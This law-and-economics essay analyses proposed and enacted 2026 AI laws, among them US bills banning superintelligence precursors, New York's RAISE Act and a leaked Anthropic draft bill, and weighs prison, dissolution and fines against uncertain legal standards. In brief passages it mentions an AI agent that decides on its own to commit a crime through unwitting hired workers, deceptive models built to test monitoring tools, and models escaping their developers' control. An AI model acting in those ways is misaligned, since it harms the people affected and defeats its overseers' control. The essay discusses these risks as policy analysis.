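Money paid after an accident normally compensates the victims and deters future offenders. The sponsors of the American bill fear AI-designed bioweapons that could kill tens of millions of people. If 20 million people died, a company worth $100 billion could pay at most $5,000 for each of them. If humanity lost control altogether, there might be no court to order payment. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that the common-sense response to a risk of extinction is to prevent superintelligence outright.

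This is a good argument against relying on compensation, but it applies to prison too, since a sentence that starts after the catastrophe is as useless as a fine. The law has to punish people earlier, while they are building the system or trying to, which helps explain why both bills cover precursors. Shavell's 1985 article gives some support for this. Criminal law usually punishes attempts less severely than completed harms, and he found no advantage for deterrence in doing so. But the earlier the law intervenes, the harder it is to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

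### Slowing down as the aim

Supporters partly agree with critics that such penalties will frighten people away from useful work, and they accept that some benefits will be lost or delayed. In a statement that Stan quoted, Sanders compared AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should not just ease off the accelerator: "You hit the brakes." ControlAI's draft would rule out the defence that the work was meant "to produce benefits of any kind". Neither campaign wants to stop all AI. Casar said that his bill would not pause every system, and California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* quoted a ControlAI statement that specialised AI in science and medicine boosts growth and public services.

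Nobody has measured whether this is a good bargain, but the break-even point is easy to calculate. Let B be the value of the useful work that severe penalties would stop, and H the harm. Let d be the amount by which severe penalties lower the probability of that harm, compared with a milder law. The severe penalties are worth having if

dH > B,

so d has to exceed B/H. The table gives some values.

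| Size of the harm | Reduction needed if the lost work is worth $100 billion | Reduction needed if it is worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1 percentage point | 10 percentage points |
| $100 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| $260 trillion (20 million deaths at $13 million each) | 0.04 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

The $13 million is roughly the value US government agencies place on preventing one death. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent and thinks severe penalties would remove a fifth of that risk expects a reduction of 10 percentage points, which is enough to break even in nearly every case in the table. Someone who puts the risk of a $10 trillion harm at 1 percent would need the penalties to eliminate that risk to break even on $100 billion of lost work.

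The probability of catastrophe can be far higher than d, the amount by which a law reduces it. If a company in another country would build the same system a year later, an American law might reduce the risk only slightly, however great the danger. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a domestic pause without an international agreement for this sort of reason. Both bills direct their governments to seek such an agreement, and Sobel concedes that his bill may not secure one on its own.

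When the potential harm is very large, a law's mistakes also do more damage. If the harm is $260 trillion, a law that raised the risk by 0.04 percentage points, perhaps by discouraging safety research, would add $100 billion in expected damage. The supporters' answer also covers only risky work. If the researcher with the debugging tool drops a lawful and harmless project, B rises with no change in d.

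### Liability without proof of fault

Both bills require some fault for their main offences. ControlAI's draft requires little, since it counts a developer as reckless for failing to consider a substantial risk that a reasonable person with the same expertise would have taken into account. This standard is close to what American lawyers call negligence.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further and proposes strict liability offences for AI developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. He is concerned about AI agents that hire people through freelance websites. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent decides to commit a crime to achieve it. It pays one person to photograph a building and another to deliver a package. Neither knows about the crime, the user never asked for it, and the developer didn't foresee it. The agent has no legal personality,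 so a prosecutor who must prove intent may have nobody to charge.

Strict liability would close that gap, but according to Shavell's 1986 article, a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has a stronger reason to be careful under a negligence rule. Taking enough care removes the risk of punishment under that rule, while under strict liability more care only makes punishment less likely. But a careful company also pays nothing under a negligence rule for the accidents it still causes, so it may take on too many risky projects. Strict liability discourages the projects themselves, so it suits people who want less AI development better than people who want the same amount done more safely.

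### Certainty against severity

The main empirical objection comes from criminology. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) reviews decades of research on policing and sentencing. It concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long sentences longer adds little deterrence. One study it discusses followed young offenders in Florida past their 18th birthdays, when they began to face much longer adult sentences, and found that their offending barely fell.

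*What Works?*, a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and three co-authors, combined the results of 58 studies on corporate crime. The studies tested new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punitive sanctions alone had little measurable effect. Combinations worked best, and the review also supported regular inspections alongside some education of the industry.

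Reputation may be part of the reason. In a theoretical paper, the economists Fluet and Mungan argued that raising the likelihood of punishment can deter more than raising its severity, even if offenders don't enjoy risk. In a simple version, a convicted offender suffers the sanction S plus a loss of reputation R, so the expected loss is p(S + R), where p is the probability of conviction. Doubling p raises this loss more than doubling S does, because doubling S leaves R unchanged.

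Supporters can reply that frontier developers are few and visible. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and a large data centre, so the company responsible is easier to identify than a burglar. ControlAI's draft would also require the main suppliers of computing power to record who uses it and for what, and would add inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Severe penalties would then add to the deterrent effect of likely detection. Nagin's evidence is also mostly about ordinary crime and compares long sentences with longer ones, so it casts more doubt on sentences of 20 years or life than on prison itself.

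The reply is strongest for large training runs and weaker for a model's capabilities or a company's internal use of it, which even the developer may not know about. According to the sponsors' own statement, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July 2026. Outside inspectors might well take longer.

High certainty would also make fines more effective, which weakens the argument from judgment-proof companies. If a company worth $100 billion faced a 90 percent chance of punishment, a fine alone could deter any project worth less than $90 billion to it. Supporters of prison would then have to argue that the project is worth more than that, or that executives will risk their shareholders' money but not their own freedom.

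## The case that severe penalties under unclear rules stop useful work

Executives who would risk their shareholders' money but not their own freedom may also turn down lawful projects if they cannot tell which projects are lawful. Critics of severe penalties can draw on a standard model of how people respond to vague rules, though in that model vague rules can also make people careless when penalties are mild.

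### How much care people take when the rule is vague

Richard Craswell and John Calfee developed the model in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In their model, people can lower the probability of punishment by being more careful, whereas Becker's condition, b > pS, treats that probability as given.

Let x be the level of care, c(x) its cost, P(x) the probability of punishment at that level and S the sanction. The person or company chooses x to minimise

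c(x) + P(x)S.

At the best choice, a little more care neither raises nor lowers this total, so its derivative is zero:

c'(x) + P'(x)S = 0, or c'(x) = −P'(x)S.

The left side is the cost of a little more care. P'(x) is negative because care makes punishment less likely, so the right side is the resulting fall in the expected sanction. People add care until the two sides are equal, without considering how it affects anyone else.

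Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing before a company releases a model. Each week of testing costs $1 million, and the sanction for inadequate testing is $15 million. Ten weeks would be best for society, because an eleventh would cost more than the harm it prevented. If everyone knew that courts would require exactly ten weeks, the company would test for ten, since $10 million is less than the sanction.

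Now suppose the company thinks courts might require anything from 8 to 12 weeks, all equally likely. Within that range, each extra week lowers the probability of punishment by 25 percentage points, which is worth $3.75 million to the company. It tests for 12 weeks. If courts might require anything from zero to 20 weeks, an extra week lowers the probability by only 5 points, which is worth $0.75 million. Each week then costs more than it is worth, so a company with no other reason to test skips testing.

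Courts would require ten weeks on average under both mild and wide uncertainty, but their errors in the two directions do not cancel out, because companies respond differently in the two cases. Mild uncertainty leads companies to take too much care, because a small extra margin makes them almost completely safe. Under wide uncertainty, extra care protects a company little, because a careless company might escape punishment and a careful one might not.

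But the size of the sanction matters too. If the company faces a penalty it considers as bad as losing $1 billion, each week of testing in the wider range saves it $50 million, so it tests for all 20. A very vague rule can leave companies careless if the fine is modest, but it makes them far too cautious if the penalty is drastic.

In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), Calfee and Craswell argued that the excess care comes from the penalty for a slight breach. In one example, a railway's sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. Suppose the law permits a level of risk that causes $8 million of expected damage, and the railway causes $8.1 million. If it must pay for all the damage, this slight breach costs it $8.1 million, so it has a reason to stay well within the limit, wherever that might be. If it must pay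 only for the $0.1 million that its breach added, a small mistake costs it very little, and uncertainty can lead to too little care but never to too much. Dissolution and long prison terms are at the opposite extreme, since a court could impose them for a slight breach.

In the same paper, Calfee and Craswell found that a common argument for very large penalties works, for a fixed fine, only when the choice is all-or-nothing, such as whether to commit murder. Economists often recommend dividing the harm by the probability of punishment, so a $10 million harm with a 10 percent chance of punishment calls for a $100 million fine. When the choice is how much care to take, the fine should instead equal the harm that a little more care would prevent, divided by the resulting fall in the probability of punishment. If courts might require anything up to 20 weeks of testing, the tenth week prevents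 about $1 million of harm and lowers the probability by 5 points, so the fine should be $20 million. Any larger fine makes the company test for the full 20 weeks. Craswell (1999) later found in *Deterrence and Damages* that the best penalty can be lower or higher than the usual formula implies, depending on how the law sets penalties.

Deciding whether to build a superintelligence resembles the murder case, so the usual formula may suit that part of the Sanders and Casar bill. But how much a debugging tool may speed up research is a matter of degree.

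### Withdrawing altogether

In the testing example, 20 weeks of care removed the risk of punishment. Under the ban on precursor traits, care may not help much. The researcher can run every test she likes on her debugging tool, and a court could still decide that it accelerates research "greatly". Some probability of punishment then remains at every level of care. If b is her benefit from the project, she goes ahead only if

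b > c(x) + P(x)S

at the best level of care available to her. If S is large enough, no level of care satisfies this condition and she drops the project.

Baker and Raskolnikov gave a reason to expect that uncertainty about a rule would affect a company's profits more than the level of care it takes. When a rule becomes less certain, a company already taking the best level of care gains little by changing that level, but the higher chance that a regulator will disapprove still reduces its profit. They thought this explained why large, well-advised companies sometimes accept a less favourable rule as long as it is clear. If a company's expected profit falls below zero, it has no reason to stay in the market.

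Suppose a lawful AI project would bring a firm $50 million and would be worth $300 million to society. A court has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly holding the project illegal. For simplicity, the firm keeps the $50 million even if it is convicted, and dissolution destroys the firm's whole value.

| Firm and sanction | Loss if convicted | Expected loss | Break-even probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
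| $100 billion firm, fine | $100 million | $0.5 million | 50% | Proceeds |
| $100 billion firm, dissolution | $100 billion | $500 million | 0.05% | Stops |
| $20 million start-up, dissolution | $20 million | $0.1 million | None | Proceeds |

The large firm would need to be 99.95 percent sure of winning in court before it risked dissolution, and few lawyers would sign an opinion that confident about a word like "greatly". The judgment-proof start-up would go ahead even if certain to lose, because the project is worth more than the company.

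Dissolution therefore most strongly deters the firms with the most to lose. A firm's value is a poor guide to how dangerous any one of its projects is, although supporters may see this effect as an advantage because the companies that train the largest models are among the most valuable in the world. A conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising would have a strong reason to drop a small, harmless AI project, because the project would put the advertising business at risk. Society keeps most of the $300 million if a start-up can do the same work equally well, but may lose all of it if the work needs the conglomerate's data centres.

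The result also depends on how likely a judge is to dissolve a convicted firm. If a judge would order dissolution in only one conviction out of 20 and a small fine in the rest, the large firm's expected loss falls to about $25 million and it goes ahead. The threat of dissolution stops this project only if the firm thinks a judge would order it in at least one conviction out of ten.

### Why individuals may stop before companies

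Like the researcher with the debugging tool, most people who risk prison keep only a small part of what a project earns, and an even smaller part of its value to society. Suppose the engineer who leads the $50 million project would get a $100,000 bonus and would pay $10 million to avoid the likely sentence. She breaks even at a 1 percent chance of prison, while a company that risks only a $100 million fine breaks even at a 50 percent chance of being fined.

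Companies sometimes stop work before individuals do. A $100 billion company facing dissolution would stop long before an individual would. A founder who owns half of a start-up keeps far more of the gain than a salaried engineer, so he may accept a risk that his staff will not.

Shareholders can spread their savings over many companies, so losing one costs most of them a few percent of their wealth, but nobody can spread a prison term this way. Companies can insure their managers against legal fees and many civil claims, but not prison. Calfee and Craswell showed that people who dislike risk have a stronger incentive to take too much care, because they will give up more for any given reduction in the chance of punishment.

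A project usually needs approval from several people. If ten people have to approve, and each is 90 percent likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all ten approve is about 35 percent. The company can replace some of those who refuse, but it may have only one engineer who fully understands the system.

Lawyers are often the most cautious of the ten. A lawyer who approves a project that ends in a prosecution may lose the client and her reputation, while hardly anyone will notice if she blocks a harmless one. Competition between law firms limits this caution, since a client can look for bolder advice. But a private lawyer's letter is normally no defence, so a second opinion is less comforting to someone who might go to prison if it is wrong.

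Investors and suppliers can stop a project that its own developers would continue. Because the precursor ban covers funding, a venture capitalist with small stakes in 80 companies might sell the stakes that look legally doubtful. The ban also covers possession, so a cautious cloud provider might worry that storing a customer's model counts. If the provider is worth $1 trillion and makes $100,000 a year in profit from that customer, a one-in-ten-million chance of dissolution cancels out a year's profit. The start-up in the table depends on such companies for computers, even if it does not fear dissolution.

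### What AI could lose

No legislature has enacted the prison or dissolution penalties in these bills, so critics can only predict what work the penalties would stop. The bills' wording supports some predictions better than others.

Safety research on capable models is an obvious example of useful work that could stop. To test whether a monitoring tool can catch a deceptive model, a team needs a model that can deceive. Read literally, the precursor ban would prohibit the team from building or possessing one. The team could switch to weaker models, but its results might not hold for the systems that people worry about. Overdeterrence would add to that loss if, for example, a university also closed a lawful project on weaker models because its lawyers could not tell whether the ban covered it.

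Medicine and science face a similar problem. A model that helps design vaccines needs detailed knowledge of viruses, and some of that knowledge might also "uplift" weapons design, which is a precursor trait. A company unsure how much help counts as uplift might strip most of the virology out of its model or refuse to sell it to biologists. Casar's assurance that his bill would not pause every system helps developers of specialised tools more than laboratories that rely on general-purpose models.

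Developers who publish their models' weights cannot recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them, so being careful after release does not reduce their legal risk. A company that runs a model on its own servers, by contrast, can patch it or switch it off if an official objects. The September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar increased the risk for open-weight developers by covering easily modified systems, but even without that wording, an open-weight model may already have a precursor trait when it is released.

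The penalties would hurt small developers mainly through their effects on founders, investors and suppliers, for the reasons above. These developers also have less money for legal advice. A $50,000 opinion on the meaning of "automate" is a trivial expense for a large laboratory but perhaps a month's budget for a four-person company.

Well before these bills, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argued in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that prolonged legal uncertainty is as bad for innovation as rules that are too strict. They focused mostly on harms that developers could not have foreseen, and argued that investors cannot calculate their risks without knowing how courts will treat such cases. Their argument draws on legal theory and the experience of earlier technologies, and they did not measure any lost AI projects. They proposed guarantee schemes, at least partly funded by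 industry, to compensate victims. Such schemes could make the financial risk more predictable, but could not remove the risk of prison.

### The critics of the 2026 bills

The best-known critics of the Sanders and Casar bill object more to its scope than to its penalties. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, posted *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) on the day the sponsors announced the bill. He was open to a pause, perhaps of several years, and had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. But he thought a permanent, US-only ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave the country behind. He also complained that the bill put hypothetical risks ahead of current ones.

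He made two points about unclear rules. He called the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI against human performance, and he warned that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". For example, if most leading models arguably break a vague law, an administration can prosecute the companies it dislikes and leave its friends alone. Companies then have a reason to please the government as well as to make their models safer.

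Marcus preferred a rule, in Anthony Aguirre's wording, that would let developers build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. He thought this would give companies a reason to do the safety research, whereas only an act of Congress could lift a permanent ban. He did not discuss prison or dissolution in his own argument, so the argument would apply equally to a ban backed only by fines.

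Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded the same day in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026). He stressed the loss of medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families, and argued that many of the worst risks were still speculative. He also said that safety research should proceed alongside more capable systems, and that China would not stop just because the United States did. If he is right about the benefits, stopping useful work would sacrifice a great deal. But he does not address how much lawful work people would abandon because they could not tell what was prohibited.

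Del Schlangen's article in Reason comes closest to the argument about severe penalties under unclear rules, because he criticised the vague traits and the criminal penalties together. He objected that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but supporters consider that the purpose of the bill. His complaint that the penalties apply to reckless violations is harder to dismiss, because the bill does not define "greatly".

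Tennessee's bill drew a more detailed legal critique. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* reported that Senator Becky Massey's bill listed eight kinds of training that would be crimes. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) singled out a clause against knowingly training AI to "simulate a human being", including in appearance, voice or mannerisms. Chatbots are meant to imitate human conversation, and the leading ones had offered voice modes for more than two years. The definition of AI in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) was also broad, beginning with any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. The clause might therefore have covered a navigation app that reads out directions in a natural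 voice.

The National Law Review commentary predicted that companies would either withdraw popular products or keep selling them under threat of prosecution. Since developers train one model for the whole country, it expected one state's law to affect users everywhere. It acknowledged some real harms, citing at least six cases in which minors had allegedly talked at length with chatbots that encouraged self-harm or suicide. But it argued that narrower laws like those in California and New York dealt with these harms better.

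It also warned that developers rarely control how other companies retrain their models. This argument is weaker, because the bill's knowledge requirement would have given the original developer a good defence if a customer did the retraining.

Nobody can check these predictions, because the felony never took effect. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026), the legislature amended the bill on April 23, 2026, and the governor signed it on May 22. The final law only requires a state advisory commission, TACIR, to study AI and report by January 31, 2027. The House passed it 88 to 0 and the Senate agreed 26 to 4. The votes don't show why legislators dropped the criminal penalties, though few of them can have thought the felony was urgent.

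### The same law can deter too little

Supporters of severe penalties can point out that companies often go ahead when the law is unclear. AI developers trained models on copyrighted books before courts had settled whether this was legal, which shows that legal uncertainty alone need not stop an industry. But the possible gains were huge and the expected penalties were mostly financial, so we can't infer from this example what the same companies would do if their executives risked prison.

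The model behind the critics' case also predicts too little deterrence when punishment is unlikely. The company in the earlier example faces a $1 billion sanction and might have to test for anything up to 20 weeks. If the state would detect only 1 percent of violations, each extra week of testing costs the company $1 million but saves it only $0.5 million in expected sanctions, so it skips the tests.

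The same penalty can stop a harmless project while failing to stop a dangerous one. Suppose the $100 billion firm also has a secret, dangerous project that could earn it $10 billion and carries a 5 percent chance of conviction. Even if conviction would destroy the whole firm, the expected cost is only $5 billion, so the firm continues with the project, as in Coffee's deterrence trap. It still drops its lawful $50 million project, which has an expected cost of $500 million.

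Replacing dissolution with a $100 million fine would bring back the lawful project, but the expected cost of the dangerous one would fall to $5 million. Critics who want a milder penalty therefore also need another way to stop the dangerous project. If dissolution remained the penalty, raising the chance of conviction from 5 to 15 percent would stop it, because the expected cost would rise to $15 billion. But if the rule stayed vague, the extra inspectors and prosecutors might also bring more cases against lawful projects.

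## The case for clear rules first and graded penalties

Extra inspectors would threaten fewer lawful projects if they enforced a rule that everyone already understood. A third group therefore wants legislators to define the forbidden conduct first, introduce penalties later and keep the harshest ones for the worst breaches. This approach allows long prison terms, although the laws closest to it so far rely on fines. Its supporters disagree about what the rule should require.

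### Licences, disclosure and lawsuits

Supporters of licensing want a regulator to approve the most powerful systems before anyone builds or sells them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed this in 2023, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have required permits. New York may adopt a partial version. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), a proposed successor to the state's AI safety law would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power companies use.

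Others would let companies decide whether to build but require them to disclose what they are doing. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and they pay fines if they don't. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said it would set "clear expectations", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*.

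A third approach relies on lawsuits by victims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Rachel Ventura introduced in February, sets out when people can sue AI developers over defective design or inadequate warnings. Lawsuits alone don't solve the problem of companies that can't pay the damages they owe. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages for small accidents that could have been catastrophes.

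Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million, but a company worth $100 billion could pay only a hundredth of the damage. If courts added $1 billion in punitive damages to every small accident, which the company could afford, its expected payment would rise by $10 million (1 percent of $1 billion), enough to cover the expected harm from the catastrophe. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million figure, and a tenfold error would change the damages tenfold. A company pays insurance premiums whether or not anyone sues, so insurance affects even a company that expects to escape judgment.

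### How the design tools change the threat

When a duty takes effect before its penalty, the sanction S is zero for a while. In that time regulators can publish guidance and lawyers can see how officials interpret the wording. Guidance that plainly excluded debugging tools would remove most of the threat to the researcher before enforcement began. But until then, nothing deters a company that is willing to break the rule. A delay therefore suits a duty to publish reports better than a ban on something irreversible.

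Advance approval brings the probability of punishment p close to zero for an approved project. The $100 billion firm in the previous section dropped a lawful $50 million project for fear of dissolution. If applying for approval costs $1 million and the delay costs $5 million, the firm applies, because an approved project still earns it $44 million. Approval helps less with a project worth $3 million, since the application alone would take a third of that. Officials may also be too cautious, since the public will blame them for approving a disaster but will seldom hear about a useful project they rejected.

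A safe harbour protects anyone who follows stated steps. In the earlier example of a vague testing rule, the company skipped testing when the sanction was $15 million and tested for all 20 weeks when it was $1 billion. Suppose the law guarantees that ten weeks of testing, the best amount for society, is always enough. The company then tests for ten weeks in both cases, because that costs $10 million, which is less than the $15 million or $20 million it would otherwise expect to lose. So a safe harbour can correct too little care as well as too much. Its success depends on the regulator choosing the right steps, because few companies will do more than the law requires.

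A knowledge requirement lowers p for people who did not know the relevant facts, but not for the researcher if she has only misread the word "greatly". A willfulness requirement would help her. If prosecutors could prove in one case in ten that she knew she was breaking the law, her chance of punishment would fall from 3 percent to 0.3 percent and her expected sanction to $30,000. The requirement would also protect people who deliberately broke the law but were careful about what they wrote down.

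### Why equal penalties encourage larger breaches

The remaining tool is a penalty that rises with the gravity of the breach. The economist George Stigler gave the main reason for it in 1970. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) points out that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Such a punishment lacks what economists call marginal deterrence, the extra threat that keeps someone who is already breaking the law from doing something worse.

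Let b₁ be the gain from a small breach and b₂ the larger gain from a big one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of punishment, and S₁ and S₂ the sanctions. A company that has decided to break the law stops at the small breach if

b₁ − p₁S₁ > b₂ − p₂S₂,

which is the same as

p₂S₂ − p₁S₁ > b₂ − b₁.

To deter a company from choosing a big breach over a small one, the expected sanction has to rise by more than the gain does. If both breaches carry the same sanction and the same probability of being punished, the expected sanction does not rise at all, so the company always prefers the big breach.

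Suppose a company worth $100 billion could gain $6 billion from a system that slightly breaks the rules on automating research, or $9 billion from one that automates it completely. Each carries a 5 percent chance of conviction. If the penalty for both is dissolution, the company expects to lose $5 billion either way. It nets $1 billion from the small breach and $4 billion from the big one, so it automates research completely. If a $20 billion fine replaces dissolution for the small breach, the expected fine is $1 billion. The small breach then nets $5 billion, which is more than the $4 billion from the big one, so the company chooses the small breach.

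The milder fine would fail to deter some companies that the threat of dissolution would have stopped, such as a second company that could gain only $2 billion from the small breach. Grading is worthwhile if the big breach is much more harmful than the small one. Supporters of the harshest bills can fairly say that all steps towards superintelligence are almost equally dangerous, which would make grading wasteful. Their American bill sets maximum sentences, so judges could give lighter ones for smaller breaches, but a company could not rely on that in advance.

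Stigler noted that the state usually pursues serious offenders harder, so p₂ may exceed p₁ and sentences of equal length may carry different expected sanctions. He also observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime. If a lawful project carries a probability p₀ of punishment, breaking the law adds only (p₁ − p₀)S to the expected sanction. A vague law therefore deters violations less when it also puts lawful projects at risk of punishment. With p₁ at 5 percent and p₀ at 2 percent, the company in the example would add $3 billion to its expected sanction by breaking the law, not $5 billion.

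### Rules and standards

Legislators can decide what the law requires before people act or leave a court to decide afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow calls the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow explains that a rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule because they can easily find out what it requires.

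The choice depends partly on how often the law will apply. Suppose an agency would spend $20 million to define "greatly accelerate" precisely, and the definition would save each project $500,000 in legal advice and court costs. The definition would pay for itself after 40 projects. Thousands of tools speed up AI research a little, so it is probably worth writing. For conduct that is rare and varies a lot, it may be cheaper to let courts decide the few cases that arise.

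A computing threshold is a very simple rule, so it will cover some harmless medical models and miss some dangerous small ones. Kaplow separates the question of how simple a law is from the question of when its content is decided. A more complicated rule might therefore be enough, without the flexible standard that critics of computing thresholds often favor. The EU AI Act takes a middle course for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the list.

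A definition based on capability can be a rule or a standard. The first precursor trait in the Sanders and Casar bill is a standard, because a court would decide what "greatly" means after somebody had built the system. It would become a rule if a regulator published a fixed set of research tasks and banned systems that completed more than half of them without help. Even then, a developer could not be sure whether a model would be banned until it had trained the model. So such a rule works better for deciding whether a company may deploy or keep a system than for punishing the people who trained it.

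A definition based on the final outcome is worse than either. Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) objected that a ban defined by extinction could apply only after extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) She wanted lawmakers to ban measurable precursors instead and to attach strict liability, so that good intentions would not be a defense for a company. She is stricter on penalties than most of this group but just as insistent on clear definitions.

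Hernandez's model was nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is somewhat generous, because neither example is a treaty ban. International inspectors use the plutonium figure to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines. Deception is also harder to measure than plutonium. Her examples of precursors, which she called merely illustrative, include "systematic deception", a phrase that would need as much interpretation as the wording in the Sanders and Casar bill.

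### What the enacted laws impose

The EU AI Act has the clearest delay between duty and penalty. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act from August 2, 2025, such as documenting how they built their models, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches until August 2, 2026. An official code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, came out three weeks before the duties began. The Commission can fine developers only for intentional or negligent breaches, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

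California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Fines depend on severity and triple for repeat violations, according to New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), and only the attorney general can sue for them. Legislators had earlier considered much higher fines, and a superseded text in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) allowed up to $10 million for some breaches.

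The last column of the table gives the largest fine for one first violation by a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Law | Duties begin | Fines begin | Maximum fine | Company with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
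| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million |

New York also requires registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the section gives officials no power to refuse a developer because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

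Both state laws fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan. Because the developer wrote the plan, it can hardly claim that it did not understand the rule. The fines also give it a reason to promise as little as the law allows.

### Illinois SB 3444 and Anthropic's draft bill

Two recent proposals would demand less of developers. One of them, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", which it defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from certain causes. A developer would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code or by giving a federal agency access to its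 models for testing.

OpenAI supported the bill, while critics described it as unusually permissive, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. By Stigler's argument, the shield is flawed because it covers only the largest harms. If a developer carelessly released an agent that carried out a cyberattack, the victims could still sue for negligence over $900 million of damage, but a developer that had followed its protocol would owe them nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

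Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need a federal court order. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

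Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, complained that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would require a court to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

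The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California and New York, and would never allow the Commerce Department to set safety standards. That would make the rules too hard to change. Developers would know exactly what was required of them, but only Congress could correct a wrong threshold. The court process would reduce the chance of both mistaken orders against harmless models and justified orders against dangerous ones.

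Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs later conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

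### Slow rules, evaded thresholds and small fines

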